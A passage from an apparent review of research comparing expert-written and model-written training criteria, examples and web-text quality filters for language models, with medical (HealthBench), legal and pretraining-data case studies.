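| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| An overall mark from the judge | 23.9% |
| An overall mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physician-written criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, based on reference answers | 35.9% |

Physicians' criteria did no better than criteria a model derived from reference answers. When the model didn't have those answers, its criteria did 2.8 points worse than the physicians'. Gunjal and colleagues take this as evidence that expert guidance is crucial, whether experts provide the criteria or the answers behind them.

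The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. In another of their tests, criteria that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, only 0.6 points below the physicians'. Two tables also give different scores, 35.9% and 37.2%, for what appears to be nearly the same set-up, so differences of about a point mean little. A newer model than GPT-4o might well close the remaining gap, but this experiment can't show that.

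How the team used expert knowledge made a larger difference. Training the model to imitate expert answers gave the worst result. Training it with a judge that could consult a reference answer did 11 points better, and turning such answers into criteria added another 4. A hospital that pays doctors to write reference answers could therefore waste most of their effort by choosing the wrong training method.

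Model-written criteria can be useful for training without closely resembling those of physicians. In *RubricRAG* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model captured some of the general intent of HealthBench's criteria but missed the detailed clinical points. It came closest when it could look up human-written criteria for similar questions. But the study measured resemblance rather than usefulness for training, and DataComp-LM shows that the filter closest to human judgement does not necessarily train the best model. *Health-SCORE* (2026) tested training directly. It replaced the separate criteria for each question with cheaper, reusable ones, and models trained with them improved when judged against independent criteria written by people.

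### Examples written by models

When studies compare expert-written and model-written examples, the examples often differ in more than who wrote them. *SAGE* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on model-written medical questions did much better than one fine-tuned on the original, human-curated training sets of three medical benchmarks. But the model-written questions came with detailed explanations, and the original sets were not designed to teach a language model to answer questions. The advantage may come from the explanations, which doctors could also have written.

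Results from German law show how much the design of model-written training examples matters. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), ordinary model-written questions and answers raised Gemma 3 12B's score on one open-question test from 38.7% to 41.8%, while questions written at graded levels of difficulty raised it to 54.5%. The ordinary examples lowered another model's scores, those of LLaMA 3.1, by up to 7.6 points. The study did not include a set written by lawyers for comparison.

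### What companies report

Some of the strongest statements in favour of experts come from firms that sell experts' work, such as Surge AI. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, its researchers Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write 1,000 tasks, mostly in business writing, scheduling and other office work, with 10 to 40 criteria each. Training a small model on these tasks raised the share of criteria it met on held-out tasks by 15.5 points, and its scores on two outside tests by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The expert data helped, but the company did not run the same training with model-written criteria for the same tasks. Mehta and colleagues call their comparison with such criteria "suggestive rather than controlled".

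*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes Handshake AI's method for writing criteria automatically. It still calls expert-written criteria the "gold standard", though painstaking to produce. The program has a stronger and a weaker model answer each question, and discards any criterion that the weaker model meets clearly more often. This removes many bad criteria, but it could also remove a good one. If the stronger model confidently names a dose where the weaker one refers the patient to a doctor, the program may delete the criterion that rewards the referral. Training on Rubricon's criteria gave a HealthBench result 4.5% better than training on criteria from the strongest rival program. The company did not train a model on the physicians' own criteria for comparison.

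The Chinese company Baichuan reports in *Baichuan-M2* (2025) that its criteria-writing model was 92.7% consistent with medical experts on 100 cases. The experts had picked their criteria from those proposed by software. Baichuan used GPT-4.1 to judge consistency, and two criteria counted as consistent if they addressed the same aspect of an answer. A criterion that requires the right dose could therefore count as consistent with one that requires the wrong dose, because both are about dosing.

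### Current practice

Classifier-based filtering is now standard for web text. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) lists Llama 3, EuroLLM and SmolLM3 among the models that rely on it. Typically, a large language model rates a sample of pages for educational value, then developers train a small model to predict the ratings and train trial models to see whether the filter helps. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German model for mobile phones, compared six such trials of 20 billion tokens each. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) judged filters by training billion-parameter models on the text they selected. *MiniCPM4* (2025) also selects the classifier's positive training examples by testing whether they improve a model.

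These filters have faults that may not show up in trial models. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing their information. At a common threshold, three popular filters then accepted 5% to 7% of the pages they would have rejected in their original form. The filter they studied most closely also favoured some subjects over others, which could leave a model with too little text on its intended specialism.

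Researchers still use human ratings to check automated ratings of web pages. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* reports that master's students scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than Llama did on a scale from 0 to 5, though style had a large effect on these pages. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compared filters for Arabic text by their agreement with human labels, a measure that had failed to pick the best filter in DataComp-LM. *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) used human ratings to assess the language models that rate pages, but also trained models on the filtered text, and these outperformed models trained on text selected by rules.

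Medical answers are still usually tested against physicians' criteria, but models write more and more of the training material. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) describes a medical model trained on criteria that a language model wrote from published case reports. An automatic check against the reports removed 11.6% of the criteria, and human reviewers checked 130 of the remaining items and rejected four. Such a review can catch a criterion that contradicts the report, but it can't show that a criterion a doctor would have added is missing.
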